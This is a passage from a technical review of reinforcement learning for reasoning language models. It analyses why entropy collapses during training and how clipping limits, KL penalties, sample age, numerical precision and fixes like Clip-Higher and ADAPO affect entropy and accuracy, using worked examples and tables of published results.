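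Average accuracy can hide changes in which problems a model solves. Gupta and Joshi report results for three models trained with their own majority answers as the reference. Pooled across the three, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%, yet pass@1 stayed level or rose.

Behaviour can also deteriorate when the reward marks answers correctly but leaves something out. *The Policy Cliff* cites work by Fu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason. The model's average accuracy on maths benchmarks rose from 13.59% to 28.39%, but the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 15.95% to 10.48%.

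The small accuracy losses from random flips therefore don't show that the policies were similar. The difference of 3.83 points between Lv and colleagues' noisy and clean runs implies an average total variation distance of at least 0.038 on those problems, but the actual distance could be much greater.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of continuity would apply the same small systematic error at several values of the KL coefficient β, with several seeds for each. Gupta and Joshi list no study that does this. The reporting standards they propose include multiple seeds and a separate measure of true accuracy, but not the KL coefficient.

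Decimal sums would be a suitable task because a program can check the answers exactly. The model could write its working in either of two formats that are equally accurate and equally likely under the reference model. The reward error would be a small bonus for correct answers in one format. The table shows the predicted share of correct answers that would be in that format under the optimal policy, assuming the standard KL divergence and a fixed reference.

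| Bonus | β = 0.04 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.6% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 56.2% | 73.1% | 99.995% | 100% |

The predicted share depends only on the bonus divided by β, so a bonus of 0.01 at β = 0.01 should have the same effect as a bonus of 0.001 at β = 0.001. Checking whether these two effects match is a more demanding test than checking whether a larger penalty reduces the change.

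Each value of β would also need runs without the bonus, to show how much the share changes by chance. If the share varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point shift at β = 0.04 would require about 40 runs with the bonus and 40 without, at the usual 5% significance level. Using smaller models would make that many runs practical.

The algorithm should not divide advantages by their standard deviation, because dividing would magnify the bonus. Researchers would also need to record the share throughout training, since early in training, an unpenalized run could look like one with a positive β.

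## Why does entropy fall during training?

Entropy falls mainly because training tends to reward tokens that were already likely. Raising the probability of a likely token concentrates the distribution, while raising the probability of an unlikely one spreads it out. A pretrained model's likely tokens are right more often than its unlikely ones, so on average the distribution narrows. Clipping, out-of-date samples, repetitive training data and rounding errors can all speed up the fall.

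### The covariance rule

A language model gives each possible next token v a score z(v), called a logit, and its probability π(v) is proportional to $e^{z(v)}$. If an update changes each logit by a small amount Δz(v), each probability changes by about $\pi(v)(\Delta z(v)-\overline{\Delta z})$, where $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average change, weighted by probability. Putting this into the formula for entropy gives

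$$
\Delta H\approx-\sum_v \Delta\pi(v)\log\pi(v)=-\sum_v\pi(v)\big(\Delta z(v)-\overline{\Delta z}\big)\log\pi(v)=-\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\Delta z(v)\big).
$$

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) adapts this rule from earlier work by Liu. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which happens when the more likely tokens also get the larger increases in their logits.

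With natural-gradient updates of step size η, the logit change is η times the token's advantage. Take the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an entropy H of 0.80 nats, and suppose that only one token earns a reward of 1. Subtracting the average reward from every token doesn't affect the covariance, so the rule becomes

$$
\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\pi(v)\big(\log\pi(v)+H\big),
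$$

where v is the rewarded token. For η = 0.1, this gives:

| Probability of the rewarded token | Entropy change by the rule | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.031 | −0.032 |
| 0.2 | +0.016 | +0.016 |
| 0.1 | +0.015 | +0.015 |

Rewarding a token lowers entropy if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.45 here, and raises entropy if it is below.

The three changes given by the rule add up to zero, so entropy would not change on average if each of the three tokens were equally likely to be correct. If the model is instead well calibrated, so that the token with probability 0.7 is correct 70% of the time and likewise for the other two, the average change is −0.017. Entropy falls because the model already assigns higher probability to the tokens that are more likely to earn a reward.

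Rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy only temporarily. If training keeps rewarding the token that started with a probability of 0.1, entropy climbs to 0.99 after about 17 steps, when the token's probability reaches 0.37. Entropy then falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1.

### Two equally correct answers

Ordinary policy gradients multiply the change in a token's logit by its probability, so Δz(v) = ηπ(v)A(v), where A(v) is the advantage. This strengthens the policy's tendency to narrow. In the example, rewarding the most likely token lowers entropy by about 0.010, while rewarding the rarest raises it by only 0.003. With natural gradients, the fall is about twice the rise.

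The extra factor also makes the policy favour the more likely of two equally correct answers. Suppose the tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 both lead to correct answers, while the third leads to a wrong one. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct tokens have an advantage of 0.1. A natural-gradient step raises both their logits by 0.01 and leaves the ratio of their probabilities at 3.5 to 1. An ordinary step raises the first logit by 0.007 and the second by 0.002, so the ratio grows, and the next step favours the more likely token even more.

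The table follows this process with exact gradients and very small steps.

| Probability of the wrong token | Ratio, ordinary gradient | Entropy | Ratio, natural gradient | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 3.5 | 0.80 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 9.0 | 0.38 | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 26 | 0.17 | 3.5 | 0.54 |

Let A be the likelier of two correct tokens and B the other, with logits $z_A$ and $z_B$. Under the ordinary gradient, the ratio of A's probability to B's has no upper limit. The difference $e^{-z_B}-e^{-z_A}$ stays constant throughout training, so B's logit can rise only to a fixed level, while A's can keep growing. Training slows as wrong answers disappear, but given enough time the policy would almost always choose A, even though the verifier rewards both tokens equally.

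### Entropy and accuracy in eleven models

Cui and colleagues measured the fall in entropy while training eleven base models from four families: Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and were trained on maths or code. The algorithms included GRPO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME, and the default KL coefficient was zero.

Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and then kept declining towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

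A simple formula fitted the relationship between the two:

$$
R=-a\,e^{H}+b,
$$

where R is validation accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. With made-up values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy would be 37% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 48% at 0.1 nats and at most 50%.

Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points for maths and 1.2 for code. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME all followed the same curve on the 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the constants depend on the model and its training data rather than the algorithm.

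The close fit doesn't establish that models must give up entropy to gain accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither caused the other. The formula computes accuracy from entropy, so predicting a later score requires knowing the entropy at that point, except at the ceiling.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found evidence that a model need not lose entropy to gain accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable entropy bonus that kept entropy near its starting value of 0.37 nats. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0% to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% without the bonus. Cui and colleagues meant their formula only for runs without such interventions, and they caution that it may not be universal. The ceiling it predicts therefore applies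 to runs whose entropy collapses, not to reinforcement learning in general.

### How clipping changes entropy

Park and colleagues separate the effect of clipping on entropy from the effect of the reward. For natural-gradient updates, clipping a token changes entropy, compared with an unclipped update, by an amount proportional to

$$
\pm|A|\big(-\log\pi(v)-H\big),
$$

with a plus sign at the lower limit and a minus sign at the upper one. The expression in brackets is positive for tokens with a probability below $e^{-H}$, the threshold from the covariance rule. For these tokens, the lower limit cancels a downward push that would have reduced entropy, and the upper limit cancels an upward push that would have increased it. The lower limit therefore raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it.

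This result holds only if clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens, which is realistic because a pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token whose probability starts above 0.83 can never rise enough to be clipped, since its probability cannot exceed 1. A token at 0.01 reaches the limit after its logit rises by 0.18 relative to the others, while a token at 0.7 needs a rise of 0.81. The signs could be different for a policy that spreads its probability evenly.

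Random rewards isolate the effect of clipping because they give no average push in either direction. To first order, only the two clipping terms remain, and entropy falls if the upper limit has the stronger effect. Park and colleagues attribute the accuracy gains from random rewards to this fall in entropy. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they report falling entropy in many model families, while the original experiments found gains mostly in Qwen.

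Jin and colleagues tested different limits with ordinary rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty and made four updates per batch of responses.

| Lower limit | Upper limit | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.018 |
| 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.539 |
| 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.016 |
| 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.047 |
| none | none | 0.067 |

The results agree with the theory. Relaxing the upper limit raised entropy, relaxing the lower limit reduced it slightly, and tightening the lower limit raised it. Removing both limits left more entropy than the standard settings did, so the upper limit apparently has the stronger effect. But removing both left far less entropy than relaxing only the upper limit, probably because the lower limit no longer protected unlikely tokens.

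Even without clipping, entropy fell by about 80%, so clipping is not the only cause. Clipping also doesn't prevent a collapse. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every probability ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, entropy at a given position can fall by at most 20% in one round. At that rate, it could still fall from 0.37 to 0.02 nats in 13 rounds. Real training can exceed the bound because clipping only removes a token's own gradient, and updates to other tokens can still change its probability.

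### Learning only from correct or only from wrong responses

Jin and colleagues argue that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. To test this, they trained some models only on tokens with non-negative advantages and others only on tokens with non-positive advantages.

| Tokens used | Final entropy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final entropy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
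| All | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| Advantage zero or above | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| Advantage zero or below | 0.884 | 2.180 |

The difference is very large, but the paper's explanation for it is incomplete. According to the paper, the model samples likely tokens more often, so positive advantages raise those tokens' probabilities most. However, an unlikely token gets a larger push each time the model samples it. If every sampled token had the same positive advantage, the two effects would cancel exactly on average.

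The same cancellation applies to the two training methods, because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average policy gradient. For a single prompt, training on only the correct responses and training on only the wrong ones therefore give average updates in the same direction, although their sizes can differ. The covariance rule predicts that entropy would move the same way in both cases.

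Clipping probably explains part of the difference. These runs also made four updates per batch, so clipping could take effect. Training only on positive advantages leaves only the upper clipping limit active, which lowers entropy, while training only on negative advantages leaves only the lower limit active, which raises it. Sampling noise and the optimizer may matter too. Repeating the comparison with one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, would show how much of the difference remains.

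### Older samples and repetitive data

When a recipe splits a batch of responses over several updates, every update after the first uses samples from a slightly out-of-date policy. Petrenko and colleagues report that this amplifies entropy collapse. Jin and colleagues measured this with the standard clipping limits:

| Updates per batch | Final entropy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final entropy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
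|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.038 |

More updates per batch don't always reduce entropy. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit to 1.28, entropy rose during training, and it rose faster with more updates. Extra updates evidently strengthen whatever trend the other settings produce.

It isn't clear that the age of the samples is responsible. Splitting each batch in four also quadruples the number of optimizer steps for the same number of responses. If the learning rate stays the same, the policy can move further for that reason alone. A fair test would compare runs with the same number of optimizer steps, some using fresh samples and others using old ones.

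With one update per batch, every sample is fresh and clipping has no effect, but Qwen's entropy still fell by about two thirds. The covariance rule predicts this drop for a well-calibrated model. Petrenko and colleagues similarly note that RLOO, a GRPO-like algorithm that always trains on fresh samples, avoids the amplification from repeated updates but can still lose a good deal of entropy when the base model's confidence already matches the rewards.

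The training problems also affect entropy. Jin and colleagues grouped about 17,000 maths problems into 1,000 clusters by similarity and built smaller training sets from the largest clusters. They compared these sets with random selections of the same size, which should be more varied. Training on all the problems gave a final entropy of 0.118.

| Number of problems | Final entropy, clustered | Final entropy, random |
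|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.114 | 0.118 |
| 5,031 | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| 2,538 | 0.087 | 0.104 |
| 1,246 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| 616 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

Entropy was lower with clustered problems in four of the five comparisons, but most of the differences are small enough to be normal variation between runs. The size of the training set made a bigger difference, especially below 1,246 problems. The effect of size may come from repetition rather than a lack of variety. If all the runs had the same number of steps, the model saw each problem in the 616-problem set about 28 times as often as it would have in the full set. Repeated practice makes a model more reliable on those problems, and Cui and colleagues found higher covariance on problems that the model usually solves.

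### Rounding errors

Numerical precision can affect entropy through clipping. Training software often stores model outputs in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that also hides small weight changes. The probability ratio then becomes

$$
\rho_{\text{observed}}=\exp\big(\text{bf16}(\log\pi_\theta)-\text{bf16}(\log\pi_{\text{old}})\big),
$$

where bf16 means rounding to the nearest value that the format can represent. The rounding errors in the logarithms average out to zero, but the exponential function magnifies positive errors more than negative ones. Petrenko and colleagues prove that the observed ratio is therefore too high on average.

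An upward bias in the ratio makes tokens reach the upper clipping limit sooner and the lower limit later. This has the same effect as tightening the upper limit and relaxing the lower one, both of which reduce entropy. Petrenko and colleagues found that tokens reached the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often with 16-bit rounding than with full precision. They recommend keeping the model's outputs in full precision when calculating the ratio.

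The average bias is probably too small to explain much of this by itself. For a token with a probability near 0.01, bfloat16 represents log-probabilities in steps of about 0.031, so rounding can change an individual ratio by up to 3%, but the average upward bias is only about 0.01%. The measured change in clipping is better evidence that precision matters than the theorem is.

### Does the rule predict what happens in real runs?

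Tests of the covariance rule seem to give conflicting results. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with fresh samples and plotted the covariance alongside the fall in entropy. Both were large at first and then declined, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. They write in their abstract that the two "matched exactly", but the curves only have similar shapes. They also calculated the covariance over whole responses, using log-probabilities divided by length, but measured entropy for individual tokens.

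Jin and colleagues found only weak correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy between consecutive steps. They tested five training setups with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including runs with one and four updates per batch. In contrast, Yu and colleagues report that the rule correctly predicted the direction of the change in 42 of 44 cases. The predicted and observed changes had a rank correlation of 0.986, and the median error was 12.7%.

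These tests used different measurements:

| | Jin and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | one training step | between saved checkpoints, four intervals per run |
| Tokens | tokens in sampled responses | the full vocabulary at each position |
| Stand-in for the logit change | the advantage, with or without the token's probability as a factor | apparently the actual change between checkpoints |

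The most important difference is how Yu and colleagues measured the logit change. They call their analysis "finite-difference", which suggests they compared the logits before and after each interval. If so, they tested whether the rule gives the right entropy change once the logit changes are known. This is close to a mathematical identity when the changes are small, so a good match is expected. The match confirms that the approximation remains accurate over hundreds of training steps, but it doesn't show what caused the logits to change.

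Jin and colleagues tested whether the advantages predict the change in entropy and found only weak correlations. The simple formulas assume plain gradient steps and a separate logit for every token in every context. Jin and colleagues suggest that the correlations are weak because real training uses AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update according to its recent gradients, so the logit changes are no longer proportional to the advantages. Shared weights may also weaken the correlations, because raising one token's logit can change the others. Petrenko and colleagues derive a more general rule that includes these effects and reduces to the simple form only if they are zero.

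Measurement noise probably contributes too. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is a noisy signal for any single token. A few extreme tokens also dominate the covariance. In the first step of one run by Cui and colleagues, the average contribution per token was 0.003, but the top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.112. Those tokens alone would make the overall average 0.006, so the other 99.8% must cancel about half of their effect. (Cui and colleagues propose two fixes, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that limit updates from such tokens.) An estimate that depends on so few tokens can vary a lot between steps, while the entropy change it has to predict is tiny. Differences between prompts add more noise if the logged entropy comes from a different batch of prompts at each step, as it did for Cui and colleagues. Yu and colleagues avoided this by using the same 200 prompts at every checkpoint.

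Their test was also limited because it used one seed per setup, trained only a small set of added weights, and left out a failed run. If entropy fell in most of the 44 intervals, predicting a fall every time would also have scored well on direction, so the close agreement in size is stronger evidence. Both sets of results can be correct because the rule accurately converts logit changes into entropy changes, but advantages measured at a single step poorly predict how AdamW will change the logits.

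## Does removing the KL penalty cause entropy collapse?

Removing the KL penalty doesn't by itself cause entropy collapse. In runs without the penalty (β = 0), entropy has collapsed, drifted down slowly or risen, depending mainly on the clipping limits and the number of updates per batch. The penalty can slow the fall. In one comparison from 2026, a run that used a small penalty early in training ended with twice the entropy of a run without one. The penalty improved accuracy in that comparison but held it back in two experiments from 2025.

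### Runs without the penalty

Much of the evidence for entropy collapse comes from runs without a KL penalty, such as those of Cui and colleagues on eleven base models. Those eleven runs had no matching runs with a penalty, so they can't show whether omitting it caused the collapse.

Other runs without a penalty kept much more of their entropy. He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on long reasoning, with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. When they made one update per batch, entropy declined only gradually. They tried batches of 16, 32 and 64 problems and groups of 4, 8 and 16 responses, and entropy did not collapse in any of these runs. The main run lasted 2,700 steps and reached 69.2% on AIME 2024, close to the 70.2% of the model they released.

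With two or four updates per batch, entropy dropped to very small values within a few steps, and test accuracy no longer improved consistently. This happened whether the extra updates came from splitting the batch or from going through it again. He et al. also tested whether having fewer problems per update was responsible. A run that made one update on each fresh batch of 16 problems didn't collapse prematurely, but a run that split 64 problems into four updates of 16 did. Old samples are therefore a more likely cause than small updates. The missing penalty can't explain the difference, because β was zero in both runs.

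The clipping limits can matter as much as the number of updates. Jin and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, and in their runs raising the upper clipping limit was enough to make entropy rise instead of collapse.

### Did DAPO's baseline have a penalty?

Entropy may collapse even with a KL penalty. It collapsed in the first PPO and GRPO runs in *DAPO*, but the paper doesn't give the KL coefficient β they used. If the runs followed the paper's formulas, which include a KL term for GRPO but not for PPO, entropy collapsed both with the penalty and without it.

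However, "GRPO" doesn't always imply a KL penalty, since Cui and colleagues used the name for runs with a KL coefficient of zero. DAPO's baseline is therefore not evidence for either side. DAPO's remedy is more informative, because raising the upper clipping limit increased entropy and the final recipe has no KL penalty.

### Experiments that change the penalty

He et al. compared β = 0.001 with β = 0 in the second stage of training, but their experiment can't show whether the penalty prevents a collapse. Both runs used an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell to 0.2 nats or below and grew stronger while entropy stayed below that level. The bonus would have masked most of the penalty's effect on entropy.

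Cui and colleagues tested a KL penalty towards the reference model without such a bonus, and entropy settled at a stable level instead of falling towards zero. A penalty can therefore prevent entropy collapse, at least at the coefficients they tried.

In *ReToolSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 models to answer questions by writing database queries. They used GRPO with DAPO's clipping limits and prompt filtering, and compared two runs of the small E4B model. In one run, the KL coefficient β was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. In the other, β was zero throughout.

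The decaying KL penalty slowed the fall in entropy but didn't stop it. Without the penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10, and accuracy stalled after a collapse within the first 40 steps. With it, entropy fell to 0.20, and the model was still learning after step 100. In the 31-billion-parameter model, which was also trained with the penalty, entropy started at only 0.17 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.08.

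Kakkar and colleagues describe a single run for each setting, so some of the difference could be due to chance. *Scaling Up RL* also kept a penalty but combined it with several other measures, so it is hard to isolate the penalty's contribution.

These experiments support the view that other features of training push entropy down and the KL penalty resists that push, with a strength that depends on β. Removing the penalty may or may not matter in a run where the downward push is weak.

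### How much entropy does the penalized optimum keep?

The theoretical case for the penalty starts from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which concerns models that grade individual steps of reasoning, points out that this factor is never zero, so if the reference policy gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too. The paper concludes that the policy can't collapse to a deterministic one.

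That is true only in a very weak sense, because a probability can be positive and still be far too small to matter. Language models also give every token a positive probability whether or not training includes a penalty, because of how they convert logits to probabilities. The relevant quantity is how much entropy the optimum keeps.

The table uses the earlier example of three tokens with reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a reward of 1 for a correct token and 0 for a wrong one. It gives the optimal policy's entropy, in nats, and its probability of being correct.

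| β | Entropy, only the likeliest token correct | Chance correct | Entropy, two likeliest tokens correct | Chance correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.80 | 70% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.77 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 86% | 0.67 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 95% | 0.60 | 99% |
| 0.04 or 0.001 | 0.00 | 100% | 0.53 | 100% |
| No penalty | 0 | 100% | anything from 0 to 0.69 | 100% |

When only one token is correct, a KL penalty can keep entropy high only by leaving probability on wrong tokens. With a KL coefficient of β = 1, the policy retains 0.48 nats of entropy but is wrong 14% of the time. Published recipes use far smaller coefficients, at which almost all of the entropy disappears.

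When two tokens are correct, even a tiny KL penalty keeps 0.53 nats of entropy without reducing accuracy, because it preserves the reference policy's 3.5 to 1 ratio between them. Without the penalty, a policy that always chooses the same correct token is also optimal.

### Is the objective itself designed to collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual settings make the optimum itself lack variety. A mode here is a distinct kind of high-reward response, and mode collapse means that the policy concentrates on one of them. Their argument rests on the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the optimal policy:

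$$
\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}.
$$

If two responses have different rewards, the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with the difference. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the reference model's ratio by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, so in practice the policy produces only the higher-scoring response. If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays the same as in the reference model at every β, so a correct method that the reference model uses a thousand times less often than another correct method stays a thousand times rarer.

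GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective causes the collapse no matter which algorithm optimizes it. A better optimizer would only bring the policy closer to an optimum that already lacks variety.

They propose changing the rewards so that the optimum gives all good responses the same probability. Setting the ratio to 1 and rearranging shows the bonus that the rarer response needs:

$$
r_1-r_2=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}.
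$$

For the method that is a thousand times rarer, the bonus is 6.9β, which is 0.28 at β = 0.04 and 0.007 at β = 0.001. MARA picks a good response that is likely under the reference model and raises the rewards of the other good responses to match it. This reportedly increases variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

The argument shows that a small penalty can't promote rare solutions, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of why logged entropy falls to nearly zero. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum under a small penalty is the reference policy restricted to correct responses, which can vary a great deal in wording and method.

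Suppose the reference model solves a problem a quarter of the time, writing 500 tokens at 0.2 nats each, for a total of 100 nats. Knowing whether a response is correct removes 0.56 nats of uncertainty on average. If correct responses are as varied as wrong ones, the optimum keeps about 99.4 nats, so the logged average entropy barely changes. A run whose entropy falls by 90% has lost far more than this optimum requires, unless correct responses were much less varied from the start or extra rewards, such as one for brevity, favor some correct responses over others.

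The same calculation also limits the case for the KL penalty. A high-entropy optimum helps only if training reaches it, and it doesn't protect solutions that the reference model rarely produces.

### Reward or divergence?

Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective creates the pressure toward entropy collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence. The standard direction, often called reverse KL, is often described as "mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on one peak of a distribution with several. The paper argues that GRPO therefore reinforces the first high-reward response it finds and stops searching for others.

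GX-Chen and colleagues reject this diagnosis because the optimum can also concentrate on one mode when the direction is swapped. The formula for the swapped penalty supports them when rewards are equal. It multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward, so two correct responses again keep the ratio of their reference probabilities. GRPO's usual estimator, k3, in effect already applies this swapped penalty.

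Also, if a policy can represent the optimum exactly, neither divergence favors dropping a mode at the end of training, since both are zero when the two distributions match. Li and colleagues may still be right about what happens earlier in training, when a policy can converge on the first good response it finds because it rarely samples the others.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to maximizing average reward. In its idealized model of training, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a constant rate, so the ratio grows exponentially in favor of the better outcome. The KL term "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning. The paper's alternative divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to a policy that chooses outcomes in proportion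 to their rewards.

This account fits the competition between correct and wrong responses well. But two correct responses earn the same reward in RLVR, so in the idealized model the ratio of their probabilities wouldn't change. To explain why one takes over, we have to look at how real training departs from that model.

### Why a small penalty can act too late

Ordinary policy gradients favour the likelier of two correct tokens even when their rewards are equal. In the three-token example, let A and B be the correct tokens and w the small remaining probability of the wrong one. With exact gradients and the standard KL divergence, the log of A's probability over B's changes at a rate of about

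$$
w\,(\pi_A-\pi_B)\;-\;2\beta\,\pi_A\pi_B\log\frac{\pi_A/\pi_B}{3.5}.
$$

The first term is the reward's push towards A, which fades as wrong answers disappear. The second is the penalty's pull back towards the reference ratio of 3.5 to 1.

When the ratio is 9 to 1, the pull is stronger than the push only if w is below about 0.21β, which is 0.85% at β = 0.04 and 0.02% at β = 0.001. Without a penalty, the ratio reaches 9 to 1 when w is 1%, so with β = 0.04 the pull would begin to exceed the push at about that point. With β = 0.001, the penalty would barely slow the ratio's growth, so entropy would still fall to about 0.17 nats by the time w reached 0.1%.

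Both coefficients lead to almost the same optimum, which has 0.53 nats of entropy, but with the smaller one the policy loses most of its entropy first and may not recover it before the run ends. The k3 estimator helps a little because it pulls nearly twice as hard at a ratio of 9 to 1. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation makes recovery harder because the reward's effect on the policy then fades more slowly.

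These thresholds don't apply directly to language models, because a model's responses share weights. In Kakkar and colleagues' experiment, coefficients of 0.005 and below seem to have made a difference within the first 40 steps, earlier than the example suggests.

### The cost in accuracy

The three experiments on the penalty disagree about accuracy, but they also used it in very different ways.

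| | Starting model | KL penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | base model | towards the reference model | worse |
| He and colleagues | already fine-tuned on long reasoning | β = 0.001, with the original model as reference in both stages | little further improvement in the second stage |
| Kakkar and colleagues | already tuned to follow instructions | 0.005, then 0.001, then zero from step 80 | 2.09 points better |

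Cui and colleagues found that stable entropy came with lower performance, so they looked for other ways to control entropy. A base model may have to change a lot to reason well, and a penalty that holds entropy steady can block useful changes along with harmful ones. The result from He and colleagues fits this explanation, since their penalty had pulled the policy back to the reference model.

Kakkar and colleagues trained a small model that could already answer 65.12% of the test questions. With a decaying KL penalty it reached 68.45%, which was 2.09 points higher than without the penalty, so the run without it must have gained only about 1.2 points. The difference between the two runs is about 32 of the 1,534 questions, and the comparison needs to be repeated with more seeds.

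A weak penalty that ends early may preserve some entropy without restricting the model later, but Kakkar and colleagues didn't compare the schedule with a constant positive β. Their gain could come from the penalty's early effect, from its removal at step 80, or from both. From step 80 on, both runs had the same objective, with no KL term, so any lasting advantage came from differences in the policy that arose during the first 80 steps.

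## Which fixes change clipping or the weight of tokens?

Entropy collapse is fairly easy to prevent by raising the upper clipping limit, restraining a few hundred tokens in every million, or rescaling advantages by token probability. Improving accuracy is harder. The fixes helped most where the baseline had lost much of its entropy, and in two studies, making a single update per batch did about as well as most of the fixes.

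### Raising the upper clipping limit

Clip-Higher, from *DAPO*, raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. In a correct response, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one round instead of 0.012. These increases compound, so if every round used its full allowance, the token would pass a probability of 0.5 after 16 rounds instead of 22.

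Raising the upper limit mostly helps unlikely tokens in correct responses, because likely tokens seldom reach it. This raises entropy. The tokens that hit the upper limit in DAPO's runs had an average probability below 0.2. DAPO's developers left the lower limit alone because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. In runs with ordinary rewards, averaged over three seeds, Park and colleagues found that both limits affected entropy as their theory predicts.

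In DAPO's stepwise table, Clip-Higher raises AIME 2024 accuracy from 36% to 38%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. Petrenko and colleagues provide a better test. They started from LOOP, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, and changed only the upper clipping limit. The task was AppWorld, in which a model writes code to operate simulated apps and unit tests check the result. Each figure is the average of three seeds.

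| Model | Upper limit | Normal tasks completed | Harder tasks completed | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 40% | 19% | −53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.28 | 51% | 28% | +40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.20 | 66% | 45% | −60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.28 | 73% | 52% | +298% |

These gains are much larger than the spread between seeds, which was at most 4 points. But the higher limit made almost no difference with an older model, Qwen2.5-32B. It completed 75% of the normal tasks and 50% of the harder ones with LOOP, and 74% and 50% with the higher limit. Entropy didn't collapse rapidly in the LOOP runs on this model, so the higher limit had less collapse to prevent.

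Clip-Higher has no mechanism to stop entropy rising past a useful level. When Petrenko and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-32B on competition maths with responses capped at 4,096 tokens, entropy rose by 519%. The model scored 43% on AIME 2024, compared with 51% for plain GRPO, whose entropy rose by only 40%. GRPO also normalizes its advantages, so the clipping limit may not explain the whole gap.

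Numerical precision can also cancel the effect of the higher limit. In Petrenko and colleagues' early runs of Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, entropy collapsed even with that limit. They then switched training to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bfloat16, and kept the model's outputs in full precision when calculating the ratio. Entropy then rose rapidly. In fewer than 0.1% of cases, rounding the outputs had changed whether a token was clipped. Two groups could therefore use the same limits and see entropy move in opposite directions.

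### Adjusting the limit during training

ADAPO, also from Petrenko and colleagues, adjusts the upper clipping limit based on the measured entropy. It starts at DAPO's value, ε = 0.28. If entropy is below its initial level, ADAPO multiplies ε by 1.05, up to a maximum of 0.32. If entropy is above that level, it multiplies ε by 0.95, down to a minimum of 0.2. The probability of an unlikely token in a correct response can therefore rise further before clipping when the policy is becoming too certain, and less far when it is becoming too random.

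Qwen3-32B trained with ADAPO completed 78% of the normal tasks in AppWorld and 58% of the harder ones, 5 and 6 points more than with the fixed limit of 1.28. Qwen3-8B gained only 2 points on each, about the size of the variation between seeds, although ADAPO kept entropy within 2% of its starting value.

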